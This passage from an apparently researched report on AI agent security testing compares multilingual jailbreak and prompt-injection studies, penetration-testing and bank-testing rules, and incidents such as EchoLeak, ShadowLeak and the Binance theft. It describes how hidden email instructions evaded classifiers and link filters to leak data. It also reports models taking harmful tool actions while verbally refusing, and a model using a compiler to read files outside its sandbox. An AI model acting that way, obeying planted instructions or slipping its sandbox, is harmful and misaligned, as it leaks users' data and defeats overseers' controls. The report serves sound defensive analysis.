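Nawal and colleagues tested this by asking models to summarise each harmful request in English, without any tools. The four smallest models (3 to 14 billion parameters) identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only between 10.0% and 48.4% of requests in the four lowest-resource languages.

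The judge marks an answer as not harmful if it finds no harmful help in it, so an apology for poor Swahili or a paragraph of nonsense gets the same mark as a firm refusal. Nawal and colleagues had another AI model sort the answers marked as not harmful. "Language deflection" meant that the tested model declined because of the language, and "realization failure" meant that it produced something generic, confused or incoherent.

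When the small models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of the answers marked as not harmful were genuine refusals, and 79.2% were deflections or failures. In Chinese and Hindi, the figures were 40.0% and 51.5%. The larger and commercial models did much better, with genuine refusals making up 70.4% to 90.9% in every language. No human checked this sorting, and some of the generic answers may have been deliberate evasions. Even if none of those count as failures, deflections and failures make up 62.5% of the small models' answers in Igbo and Swahili.

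This matters for the bank because safety that comes from a model's lack of skill disappears when the model improves. Suppose the bank runs its agent on a small model, and its language vendor reports very little harm in Swahili. A year later the bank switches to a model that reads Swahili well. The new model serves Swahili-speaking customers better, but it may also follow harmful instructions that the old one failed to understand, and the bank would not learn of this risk from the vendor's favourable report.

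Scoring only the text can also cause the opposite error, making a harmful act look like a refusal. Bonás and colleagues examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. By their AI judge's count, the model took the harmful action in 8.57% of them while refusing or objecting in words. The share ranged from 3.19% in Spanish to 16.14% in Mandarin. A language vendor that read only the agent's replies would record all of these cases as refusals. The percentages are uncertain because the only human check on the judge was one researcher's reading of 83 Portuguese cases. But when Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69.26% of those accompanied by a refusal or objection changed the company's records or files.

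A good way to tell caution from inability is to give the model a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one. Bonás and colleagues paired 11 harmful requests with legitimate requests, and the models completed 82.8% of these legitimate requests. The rate of harmful action was 9.48% across all pairs and 9.92% among pairs where the model had shown it could do the legitimate task, so inability explains little of the safe behaviour in that test.

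Talokar and colleagues ran a similar check and found that their three models scored between 70 and 79 out of 100 on harmless tasks in all seven languages. They concluded that poor tool use doesn't explain the weak effect of language on misuse. That conclusion is less certain for Qwen3-Next, which was hardest to misuse in Telugu. The conversation records show that in many cases it called suitable tools but got results that didn't serve the attacker's purpose. The harmless tasks were single requests, so they may not have revealed a weakness that appears only over a long conversation.

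### Planted instructions in other languages

None of those three experiments has an attacker other than the user. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025), published at a computational linguistics conference in 2026, comes closer. It translates four agent benchmarks into eleven languages. One of the four, the Agent Security Benchmark, contributed 400 tasks with attacks such as prompt injection and tampering with an agent's memory.

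With GPT-5-mini as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages, ranging from 39.2% in Italian and Spanish to 58.7% in Chinese. With Qwen2 7B, Chinese had the lowest rate of all twelve languages, at 44.7%, compared with 48.2% for English. Hofman and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2's strength in Chinese. Which languages are riskiest seems to depend on the model, just as Sakib and colleagues found no surface that was weakest for every model.

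Some of the increase for GPT-5-mini might come from bad translations, although native speakers who checked a sample found about 94% of them usable. When the researchers translated everything back into English before the agent saw it, the average attack success rate fell from 47.3% to 40.4%, which closed about half the gap with English. The effect varied widely by language. In Portuguese the rate fell from 57.0% to 30.5%, but in Hebrew it rose from 40.5% to 48.0%.

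Hofman and colleagues contradict themselves about which text they translated. They say they left the benchmark's adversarial prompts unchanged, but later attribute the successful attacks to direct translations of English jailbreak prompts. If the first account is right, the experiment shows that an agent is more easily hijacked by English text when its user writes in another language. That would also be an important gap for a bank whose injection vendor works entirely in English, but it is a different gap from the one in the Swahili invoice example. Under either account, the documents and tools stayed in English.

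The fifth experiment does include a foreign-language instruction that arrives through a tool. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They ran two unnamed models on 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated the tasks and the simulated tools.

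In 93 of the tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another 38, the user asks for something harmless, but a file or other tool result contains an instruction to send private data or money to a third party. The remaining 25 are harmless requests that an agent could handle carelessly, for example by emailing the wrong one of two people with the same name. Human annotators decided whether the agent passed each task.

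Overall pass rates were low, ranging by language from about 33% to 57% for the stronger model and from 14% to 35% for the weaker one. These figures combine very different kinds of task, so the next table gives separate pass rates for harmful users and planted instructions in four languages. The Swahili figures combine the Kenyan institute's separate counts for fraud and leaks.

| Language | Harmful user, stronger model | Harmful user, weaker model | Planted instruction, stronger model | Planted instruction, weaker model |
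|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 33% | 66% | 8% |
| Hindi | 41% | 31% | 61% | 11% |
| Japanese | 44% | 27% | 58% | 13% |
| Swahili | 33% | 13% | 79% | 32% |

Swahili made both models worse at resisting harmful users but better at resisting planted instructions. These two large changes partly cancelled out, so the stronger model's overall pass rate was only slightly lower in Swahili (51%) than in English (57%). A language vendor who tested only users' requests would have warned the bank that Swahili weakens its agent, but on this evidence the warning wouldn't have applied to the invoice.

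The stronger model passed 30 of the 38 planted-instruction tasks in Swahili and 25 in English. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. The weaker model's change from 3 to 12 is less likely to be. The participants ran each task only once, and annotators in different countries may have applied different standards.

The Canadian institute saw a similar pattern in Farsi. Both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but they also failed to run the tools much more often. When they began a harmful task, they often finished it in English but only partly finished it in Farsi. The institute suspects that the models resisted more in Farsi because they were less able to follow the planted text, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

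Inability can't be the whole explanation. In French, which both models handled fluently, the stronger model's pass rate on leaks through planted instructions was 92%, compared with 84% in English (two tasks out of 25). By contrast, the institute reports that in Korean neither model successfully refused the tasks with malicious tools.

Some of the attacks were also unrealistic. Seah and colleagues note that agents sometimes copied a planted instruction, for example from a social media profile, as ordinary text rather than treating it as an instruction. The user's request was also in the same language as the planted text. A Swahili instruction may look less suspicious in a Swahili conversation than at the foot of an English-speaking customer's invoice, or it may be easier to follow because the model is already working in Swahili, but the exercise can't show which explanation is right.

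### When AI judges disagree with people

The institutes also had two AI models judge the same runs, because few testers can afford human annotators in every language. One model disagreed with the annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The models were usually more lenient than the annotators, for instance when an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question.

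Errors of this size can reverse a conclusion. In tests with planted instructions, the Japanese institute's human annotators passed the stronger model on 66% of the English tasks and 58% of the Japanese ones, while an AI judge passed it on 26% and 29%. A vendor who used only that judge would have greatly overstated the risk in both languages and reported that the model was slightly safer in Japanese, when the human annotators had found it less safe.

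Judges are sometimes more reliable than this. Talokar and colleagues had people check part of their judges' work in all seven languages and found high agreement. Their judges had narrower questions, such as whether the agent had refused. Nawal and colleagues avoided the problem at their first stage by using software to count tool calls, which works in any language.

### Why the results differ

The five experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

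| Study | Attacker | Where other languages enter | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues | The benchmark's attacks, including prompt injection | The user's task; accounts conflict on the attack text | Success of the attack |
| Talokar and colleagues | The user, over many turns | The conversation and the tools | Completion of the harmful plan |
| Bonás and colleagues | The user, in one request | The request and the system prompt | Harmful tool calls |
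| Nawal and colleagues | The user, in one request | The request, the web page or the answer | Tool calls, then harmful answers |
| Seah and colleagues | The user, or a third party who plants an instruction | The task and the tools | Pass or fail for the whole run |

The difference in the last column probably explains much of the apparent conflict between Nawal and colleagues and Talokar and colleagues. Fetching a page from a given address takes almost no skill, so a model that half understands a request can still do it. Completing a plan with several steps takes much more skill. If an unfamiliar language makes a model both less likely to refuse and less skilled, it should reliably increase simple tool calls and have a mixed effect on completed plans, which is roughly what the two groups found.

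The attacker's method may matter too. Nawal and colleagues used openly harmful requests, so the main safeguard is the model's ability to recognise the harm. If its safety training is mostly in English, translating the requests weakens that safeguard. STING hides the harmful purpose behind a persona and a series of innocent steps. If the model already fails to recognise the harm in English, translating the attack into Telugu helps the attacker less. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

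The choice of languages also limits any comparison. Nawal and colleagues used Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole, where they saw some of their largest increases. The other groups mostly chose languages with more speakers online, with a few exceptions such as Telugu and Swahili. The groups also tested different models, and none of those they name is as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Bonás and colleagues found three models that never took a substantive action, which suggests that blunt requests in widely used languages may soon stop revealing much, but doesn't show that the same models would resist a planted instruction in Igbo.

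### Which of these experiments measure an interaction?

In all five experiments, agents with tools received text in several languages. This is enough to measure the effect of language *within* agents. Measuring the interaction between language and delivery requires all four success rates in the formula for the same attack, and none of the designs provides them.

Seah and colleagues come closest, because they tested both harmful users and planted instructions in every language. Subtracting their pass rates from 100% and putting the results into the formula gives about −29 percentage points for the stronger model in Swahili and −44 for the weaker one. The figures are +3 and −11 in Japanese, and −3 and −5 in Hindi. Taken at face value, these figures mean that planting the instruction in a tool cancels or reverses the harm done by translation in most of these cases.

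The bank shouldn't take these figures at face value, though. The harmful users' requests and the planted instructions were meant to achieve different things, so the calculation changes the attack as well as its location. The rules for passing also differ, because an agent with a harmful user has to refuse, while an agent that meets a planted instruction can pass by failing to notice it. Still, the figures are evidence against assuming that two weaknesses must combine into a greater one.

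Nawal and colleagues left out a different condition. They translated either the request or the page, keeping the other in English, but never translated both. Their results therefore can't show whether a model given a Swahili request and a Swahili page acts less safely than the separate results would predict. They did find a clear interaction between language and harmfulness. Igbo raised the commercial models' tool calls by about 34 percentage points for harmful requests and hardly changed them for harmless ones. This shows that the models' safeguards, and not just their general behavior, depend on language.

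Sakib and colleagues put identical text in two places. Repeating their method in two languages would come closest to the test the bank is missing. Testers should vary the user's language separately from the language of the planted text. They would also need to include a harmless Swahili instruction in the same document, to find out whether the agent can follow Swahili instructions at all. This is a modest experiment for a firm that already has both a set of injection attacks and someone who reads Swahili, but in a divided job like the bank's, the attacks and the Swahili reader are at different firms.

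Talokar and colleagues tested two defences across languages on Qwen3-Next: OpenAI's moderation service, which screens messages for harmful content, and a system prompt that emphasised safety. The moderation service reduced the completion of harmful tasks by 12.5% in English, 17.2% in French and only 2.4% in Telugu. The safety prompt reduced it by between 33% and 41% in every language, but lowered performance on harmless tasks by about 6%. A vendor that tested the moderation service only in English would have reported a benefit about five times as large as the one in Telugu.

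## Penetration-testing practice and attacks that crossed a test boundary

Penetration testers have worked within written boundaries for much longer than AI red teamers have, and they have detailed guidance on where a test should stop and how to report its limits. Financial regulators decided this wasn't enough for the largest banks, and they now require some firms to undergo simulated attacks that start from a critical service and can cross any of the systems supporting it.

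### How a client and a tester agree on a scope

Most conventional penetration tests look for several vulnerabilities that together give an attacker more access than any one of them would, according to *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a NIST publication (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). The tester scans for targets, attacks one, and uses any access gained to look for more. A tester who broke into the bank's upload form would then try the machines behind it, and would stop when the next machine was outside the test's scope.

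The table shows what a client and a tester usually settle in advance, with invented entries for the bank's web security firm.

| Part of the scope | What it settles | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Asset list | Systems the tester may attack | The login, the upload form and the interfaces behind them |
| Exclusions | Systems the tester must leave alone | The payments database; the model's behaviour |
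| Outside suppliers | Whose consent the tester needs | The company that hosts the website |
| Time | Dates and permitted hours | Two weeks, at night only |
| Methods | Permitted and forbidden techniques | Password guessing allowed; no changes to customer records |
| Stopping point | The result that ends the test | Opening a dummy customer's account |

Scarfone and colleagues recommend listing the systems that testers may not touch as well as those they may test. Their example of an excluded system is a payroll database that the client considers too important to risk. If another company owns part of the network, that company usually has to consent to the test in writing.

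The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for companies that handle payment cards, has a stricter rule about exclusions. The scope starts from the card data and takes in every system that could affect its security. A company may leave a system out only if an attacker who had taken it over still couldn't affect the card data. The tester then has to check this by trying to get from the excluded systems to the card data. (In a very large network, the Council accepts a check of each type of barrier instead of every barrier.)

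The bank's contract with its web firm would fail a similar rule because it excludes the model's behaviour, and an attacker who controlled that behaviour could open customers' statements and email them to anyone. The rule would require the bank to include the model or remove some of its tools, even if nobody had thought of Swahili.

The Council is less strict about suppliers. If a hosting company gives its customers a web portal for managing their servers, the customer's tester should normally not test the portal. The hosting company tests it separately and must give the customer evidence of the result. This is a long-established form of split assurance, and the evidence requirement is a useful addition.

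### Law, cost and the safety of live systems

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, written for tests of UK financial firms, warns that penetration testers need permission for every system in scope to avoid breaching the Computer Misuse Act. A tester who follows a lead onto a supplier's server without permission may therefore be committing a crime, even if the discovery would be useful to the client.

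Cost also limits testing. The PCI Security Standards Council says a test may last days or weeks, depending on its scope. Scarfone and colleagues consider the work so expensive and risky that once a year may be enough, with cheaper automated scans in between. The Council's standard requires a test at least once a year and after any significant change. For an AI agent, a new model would surely count as a significant change, and some developers release several models in a year.

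Tests can also do damage. Scarfone and colleagues warn that testers may put a system out of action, and that even experienced testers can't fully remove this risk. A client can have the test stop before a step that would cause harm. At the bank, a realistic test of the agent might send a real customer's statements to a stranger or prepare a real payment. The bank could use a copy of the system with dummy accounts, but then the result would depend on how closely the copy's tools, permissions and filters matched the live ones.

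### What a clean report leaves out

A clean report gives no evidence about systems the client excluded, methods it prohibited or attacks that would have taken longer than the test. The PCI Security Standards Council therefore recommends that every report state the test's scope and its limitations, such as restricted hours. The Council also warns that even a thorough test may miss weaknesses within its scope. For example, a tester who finds a flaw on one page of a website may miss the same flaw on another.

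Penetration tests often leave out social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. The Council doesn't require companies to test for it, but suggests that those that leave it out consider recording why, particularly if they have suffered such attacks in the past year.

The Council also recommends reporting weaknesses that the tester couldn't exploit. In one of its examples, an error message exposed login details, but an automated scan had not flagged the flaw because its severity score was low. Reporting such weaknesses helps when nobody has connected related findings, like those in the bank's four PDFs, but only if someone reads the reports together.

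One common penetration-testing practice could mislead someone testing AI. The Council advises clients to stop firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems from interfering with the test, so that it shows whether the underlying service would be secure if those protections failed. For prompt injection, OWASP advises nearly the opposite, sending attacks through the same filters and detectors that the live product uses.

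Testing with the protections off gives a cautious result only if protections never make things worse. Anthropic's handover of flagged requests to an older model shows that they can. AI products therefore need a test with everything switched on, and a test with the protections off is a useful addition.

### Threat-led tests of banks

To choose targets under CBEST, which UK regulators have used since 2014, the regulator first names the firm's important business services, such as those whose disruption could threaten financial stability or cause customers intolerable harm. The firm then proposes the key systems that support each service. Finally, the regulator and the firm agree on what the testers should try to do, such as steal data, alter it or interrupt the service.

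If the bank's regulator named payments as an important service, the scope could include the agent, the upload form, the email tool and the payment system, because a payment may depend on all of them. The question of which specialist owns which surface would come up later, if at all. But this approach doesn't guarantee a test in Swahili, which would depend on whether someone thought a likely attacker would use the language.

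CBEST also divides the work between two independent companies, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. One studies who might attack the firm and writes scenarios, and the other carries out the attacks. The testers comment on the draft scenarios, and the intelligence company continues to supply information during the attack. A small control group inside the firm coordinates both companies. So specialists can split the work and still test a complete attack, as long as they work on the same scenario.

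The Bank of England requires testing on live systems unless there are legal or ethical constraints. The attack phase lasts about 14 weeks, and the whole project typically takes 9 to 12 months. If the testers suspect that the firm has manipulated the scope to leave out vulnerable systems, they must tell the regulator.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected firms to undergo a similar threat-led test at least every three years, although a regulator can change the interval (European Union, 2022). Each test covers several or all of the firm's critical functions on live systems.

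The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows an earlier European framework called TIBER-EU. The Commission says in the preamble that conventional penetration tests are useful but often examine "a single system or environment in isolation", and that they don't assess a full attack on a firm's people, processes and technology. This is close to the case against split assurance, made by regulators with years of experience with TIBER-EU, but the preamble gives no supporting figures.

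Several of the rules would help with the bank's problem:

- The firm must choose at least three attack scenarios, and the proposed scenarios must involve different attackers and techniques.
- The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks.
- Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a login or inside information, so that they can test the later stages of an attack.
- After the test, attackers and defenders replay what happened. They also hold a joint exercise, which can cover things that the testers were unable to try.

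Leg-ups are particularly relevant to AI agents. If a tester plants 50 instructions and the model ignores all of them, the tester learns nothing about what the email tool would have allowed. With a leg-up, the tester could assume that a 51st instruction had worked and go on to test the email tool.

The firm's management and the regulator must approve the scope of these tests, and testers may not add systems without permission. At most one scenario may be speculative, while the rest must follow known threats. The bank could use the speculative one to test an instruction planted in an uploaded document, but other new kinds of AI attack might go untested until criminals had used them. The tests are required mainly of very large institutions, such as payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, so many companies with an AI agent will never have to take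 one.

The rules for pooled tests in finance give suppliers more attention than the payment-card guidance does. When several financial firms hold a pooled test of a technology supplier they share, at least one scenario must include the supplier's own systems. If several banks built agents on the same developer's model, a pooled test could in principle cover both the agents and the model.

### What the tests have found

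The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per assessment. Many weaknesses were basic. Staff stored passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, helpdesks didn't properly check who was calling, and some firms failed to separate their development systems from the live ones. Poorly tuned monitoring made some firms slower to notice the attack. CBEST can measure this delay because the defenders don't know a test is under way.

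Such weaknesses can combine into a single attack. A tester could get an employee's name from social media, persuade the helpdesk to reset that person's password, find an administrator's password in a spreadsheet and then move from a development system to a live one. Separate tests of the helpdesk and the servers might each produce a moderate finding without revealing the route from one to the other.

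But several limitations weaken these results as evidence against split testing. The Bank of England combines the findings of all 13 assessments, doesn't compare them with what the same firms' ordinary tests had found, and doesn't report how many tactics failed. Attacks through a supplier were among the most common scenarios partly because intelligence companies choose scenarios they consider plausible and severe. And a competent test of one surface should find a password in an open file share. The assessments therefore show that serious weaknesses remain at important financial firms, and that some are failures of basic security that have little to do with how the testing was divided.

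### OWASP's guidance for AI agents

OWASP leaves conventional penetration testing out of its AI testing guide because many other sources already cover it. This is reasonable, but a vendor that built its whole service from the guide would leave it out too. OWASP tries to prevent this by telling testers of agents to cover four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, the underlying infrastructure and communication between agents.

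To test the tool layer, OWASP recommends bypassing the model. The tester writes a tool call by hand, such as an email to an outside address, and sends it directly to the software meant to check such calls. If that software accepts it, the only remaining safeguard is the model's refusal to make such calls. OWASP warns that a rule written only in the system prompt doesn't reliably withstand prompt injection.

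The bank's web firm rated the unrestricted email tool a minor problem because website visitors can't call it. OWASP's test starts from the assumption that the attacker may control the model's tool calls, so under that test the unrestricted tool is a serious problem.

OWASP also recommends tests that resemble CBEST's. In one, the tester picks a goal, such as stealing data, and pursues it across several sessions by any available route. Another checks whether text planted in a searchable document can lead the agent to call a tool. OWASP advises testers to try prompt injection on every external surface, and to run single-turn and multi-turn attacks separately, because a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. A tester who follows both pieces of advice will test combinations of attack surface and conversation length, but not language, unless they include translation among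 the variations that OWASP suggests.

A separate OWASP guide helps buyers choose a vendor. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises its criteria, which treat agents that use tools as a different class from simple chatbots. For these agents, buyers should ask about several things:

- **Tools:** whether the vendor tests the tool calls themselves, including cases where an ordinary user's agent can call an administrator's tool.
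- **Memory:** whether the vendor tests across sessions, since an attacker can plant an instruction in an agent's memory one day and have the agent follow it later.
- **Several agents:** whether one compromised agent can contaminate others through the messages it sends them.

The criteria also list warning signs, including vague claims of complete coverage and a vendor that looks only at what the model writes. Buyers should ask for figures such as the rate of unsafe tool calls, and for logs that let them replay a multi-step attack.

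A bank that used these criteria would probably hire a better injection vendor, one less likely to miss a whole surface such as the agent's memory. But Help Net Security's summary mentions neither languages nor how to compare the scopes of two vendors, so the Swahili invoice could still go untested.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Real attacks show how boundaries fail, but published incidents overrepresent successful attacks because those stopped by a single good control usually get no attention. Nobody can therefore use published incidents to estimate how often attack chains succeed. An attack that crosses several systems also doesn't show that the victim had divided its testing among several firms, and a single firm testing everything might have missed the same weaknesses.

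EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. An attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later read the email, the instructions made it collect private data and put that data in a web request that the attacker could see, without the user clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past three defences. The last column of the table is a guess at which specialist would normally test each defence.

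| Defence | How the attack got past it | Likely specialist |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that detects planted instructions | The email evaded it | Prompt injection |
| Removal of suspicious links from Copilot's answers | The link used a format that the filter missed | Prompt injection or web security |
| A list of web domains that Copilot's page may contact | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched the attacker's address | Web security |

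The attack crossed the boundaries between outside email and private files, between the model's text and the web page that displayed it, and between Copilot and Teams. The attack alone doesn't show how Microsoft had divided its testing.

Testing one surface well could have been enough to prevent this attack. A web security tester could have checked whether any service on the permitted list would forward a request to an outside address. Blocking that forwarding would have stopped this version of the attack even if the email still fooled Copilot. Fixing the classifier would have been less reliable, since an attacker can reword an email to evade it.

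But the web tester might not have seen why it mattered. A Teams service that fetches web previews is working as intended, and becomes dangerous only when another system can be tricked into putting private data in the address it fetches. Aim Security, which discovered EchoLeak, followed the attack from the email to the outside server, so it could see how serious the combination was. Assessors still disagreed about its severity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while an independent score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

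ShadowLeak, a related attack from 2025, crossed the boundary between a customer and its supplier. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing data from them. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own browser and computers might have recorded nothing unusual.

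Even an excellent test of a company's laptops and network would have missed the leak, because the stolen data never passed through them. A tester could have caught it by planting a similar email and watching for the data to arrive at a server they controlled, but only if the test's scope included OpenAI's service. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

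### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 had real victims. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports the company's account of an attack that used a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the dates:

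1. In June, an employee on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered tool. Binance later replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials.
2. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job that didn't exist. The interviews included a video meeting with the supposed chief executive.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
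4. On 29 October, they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five internet-connected wallets in four minutes.

The attack moved from an engineer's job search to a work laptop, then through an AI tool to other developers' machines, and finally to the money. *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the AI tool as a way to reach the systems that sign transactions. The campaign ran from June to late October, so a typical penetration test of days or weeks would struggle to reproduce it, although a threat-led test could follow much of the route.

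None of these steps shows how Binance had divided its testing. Any one of several tests might have been enough to stop the attack. One would check whether an ordinary engineer's account could use the AI tool to reach a wallet developer's machine, and another whether the wallets would allow such a large transfer within minutes. Neither requires a clever prompt. A social-engineering test might also have helped, but attackers can choose among many employees and need only one to believe the job is real.

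Whether a prompt injection test would have helped depends on how the attackers used the AI tool. If they fooled it with planted text, an injection specialist might have found the weakness. If they gave it orders from an engineer's account, the tool could have resisted every injection and still helped them, because the orders seemed to come from a legitimate user. Limits on the tool's permissions would have helped in both cases.

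The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the theft, but North Korea denies involvement. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Those cases might show which controls stop an attack early and whether specialists working separately had tested those controls, but most studies focus on the theft.

### The compiler outside the sandbox

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a far less serious incident, in which Fable 5.1 used a compiler to retrieve files from outside its sandbox, but much more is known about the testing. Dividing the work helped here because an outside partner caught what Anthropic's internal evaluations had missed.

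The sandbox didn't help, because the compiler had access that the model lacked. By checking which files the compiler could read, a penetration tester with no AI expertise would probably have found this weakness before any model used it.

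## Ways to make one party answer for the whole

An ordinary penetration test might have found the compiler's access to outside files if somebody had thought to order one. The fourth premise of the case against split assurance is that specialists test their own parts and nobody is responsible for examining the whole. In aviation, the manufacturer is responsible for the whole aircraft and a regulator certifies it, though this arrangement can still fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

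### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both accidents involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, asked a panel from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had never assessed the safety of MCAS as one complete function. Boeing had spread the analysis over several documents and reused parts from an earlier 737 without checking carefully enough that they still applied.

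One finding closely resembles the bank's problem. A faulty reading from the sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air could activate MCAS by mistake and also set off warnings in the cockpit. Boeing analysed mistaken activation but didn't adequately consider what else might happen at the same time, including warnings that could distract the crew from the moving tail. Its assumptions about how pilots would respond to a faulty sensor came from earlier aircraft, and adding MCAS made them invalid in some conditions.

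Information also got lost between offices. MCAS began as a fairly mild function for high-speed turns. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but didn't update all of its safety documents. The description of MCAS disappeared from the draft operating manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training didn't fully know about the function.

The panel accepted that a manufacturer may record its analysis in several documents, provided they are well organised and examine the function as a whole, and that a regulator can safely delegate much of the work if it supervises the people doing it. But the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that certified parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first reviewed the safety documents related to MCAS itself, but later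 delegated them too. The panel believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The Boeing case differs from AI vendor testing in several ways. Boeing was one manufacturer assessing its own design, whereas the AI client has four independent testers. A good specialist could also have objected to some of the faults after examining MCAS alone. The function didn't compare readings from several sensors, and Boeing relied on pilots to correct a mistaken activation without first trying to remove the hazard from the design. Finally, engineers can specify what a flight-control function should do, but nobody can write a comparable specification for how a language model treats a sentence in Swahili.

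Still, the case suggests that naming a responsible party is not enough. Boeing was responsible for delivering a safe aircraft and the FAA for certifying it, but the FAA lacked a clear description of MCAS and may have lacked the experienced staff to assess one. A lead assessor with only four summaries to read would be in much the same position, even with a senior title.

When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, FAA rules let it leave unaffected areas out of the new assessment. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, which worked for separate changes but did not require them to analyze all interactions across the aircraft. A bank that replaces its agent's model and retests only the model could likewise miss problems in how the new model interacts with the rest of the system.

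### How accountants divide an audit

Accountants have long faced this problem, because a multinational company may need auditors in dozens of countries. The international standard for group audits, ISA 600 (Revised), makes one firm responsible for the opinion on the whole group. This group auditor assesses the risks, decides what work the other firms (called component auditors) should do, and directs and reviews that work. The group auditor's report normally doesn't mention the component auditors. If local law requires it to, the report must make clear that the mention doesn't reduce the group auditor's responsibility.

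The standard also deals with small errors that add up. Suppose an error of $10 million would matter in the accounts of a group with five subsidiaries. If each subsidiary's auditor ignored errors below $10 million, the group's accounts could be wrong by nearly $50 million without anyone noticing. The group auditor therefore gives the subsidiaries' auditors a lower threshold. In the bank's case, the web, injection and fraud firms each reported a minor observation, and together the three amounted to a serious weakness. A lead assessor could similarly ask each firm to report problems that seem too small to matter alone, though there is no formula for adding them up.

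The group auditor also checks the consolidation, the step that combines the subsidiaries' accounts. For example, when one subsidiary sells goods to another, the sale has to cancel out in the group's accounts, and neither subsidiary's auditor can check this alone. The bank's equivalent is a test of Swahili instructions in invoices, since neither the language firm nor the injection firm is responsible for that test.

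US rules allow a second arrangement. Under AS 1206, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the lead auditor may divide responsibility with another firm. The lead auditor's report must disclose the division and show how large a part the other firm audited, for example as a share of the company's assets and revenue. The lead auditor doesn't vouch for the other firm's work, but it must obtain confirmation that the firm is independent and properly licensed. It must also perform procedures on the consolidation, so somebody still examines how the parts fit together.

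SOC 2 reports show how to handle a supplier the auditor doesn't examine. In these reports, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. If a payroll company stores its data with a cloud provider, the report can include the provider's controls or carve them out. A report that carves them out must identify the provider's service and list the types of control the payroll company expects the provider to have. It also lists any controls that customers have to operate themselves. Customers can then check the controls expected of the cloud provider against the provider's own report.

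This could help the bank without changing who tests what. The injection firm might write that its low rating assumes the email tool sends only to approved addresses. The web firm reports that the tool accepts any recipient. Anyone who compared the two statements would see that the assumption is false. The method fails if nobody makes the comparison, and a bank that receives four long reports may file them without doing so.

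### Do divided audits miss more?

Research on financial audits gives some evidence on whether dividing the work does harm. Dee, Lulseged and Zhang (2015), in *Who Did the Audit?*, studied US-listed companies whose lead auditors had used other firms. When official filings first revealed this, the companies' share prices fell, and investors reacted less strongly to their reported earnings. These companies also had higher audit fees than matched companies and larger unexplained accounting adjustments, a common but crude sign of a weaker audit. However, companies that need several auditors are often harder to audit, and matching may not fully remove that difference.

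In a joint audit, two firms sign a single opinion and are both responsible for it. The evidence that this improves audits is mixed. *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (Zerni and colleagues, 2012) found that Swedish companies that voluntarily chose joint audits had smaller unexplained accounting adjustments, more cautious earnings figures and better credit ratings than others. But these companies may have been more careful to begin with, since they paid for a second auditor that the law didn't require. Denmark allows a cleaner comparison because it abolished compulsory joint audits in 2005. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found no significant change in audit quality afterwards.

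Together, these studies fit the idea that shared responsibility for the whole audit matters more than the number of firms, but none tests it directly. They don't show that using more firms makes an audit worse. The findings also may not apply to AI safety testing, because unexplained accounting adjustments are very different from successful attacks on an AI agent.

### A lead auditor for AI

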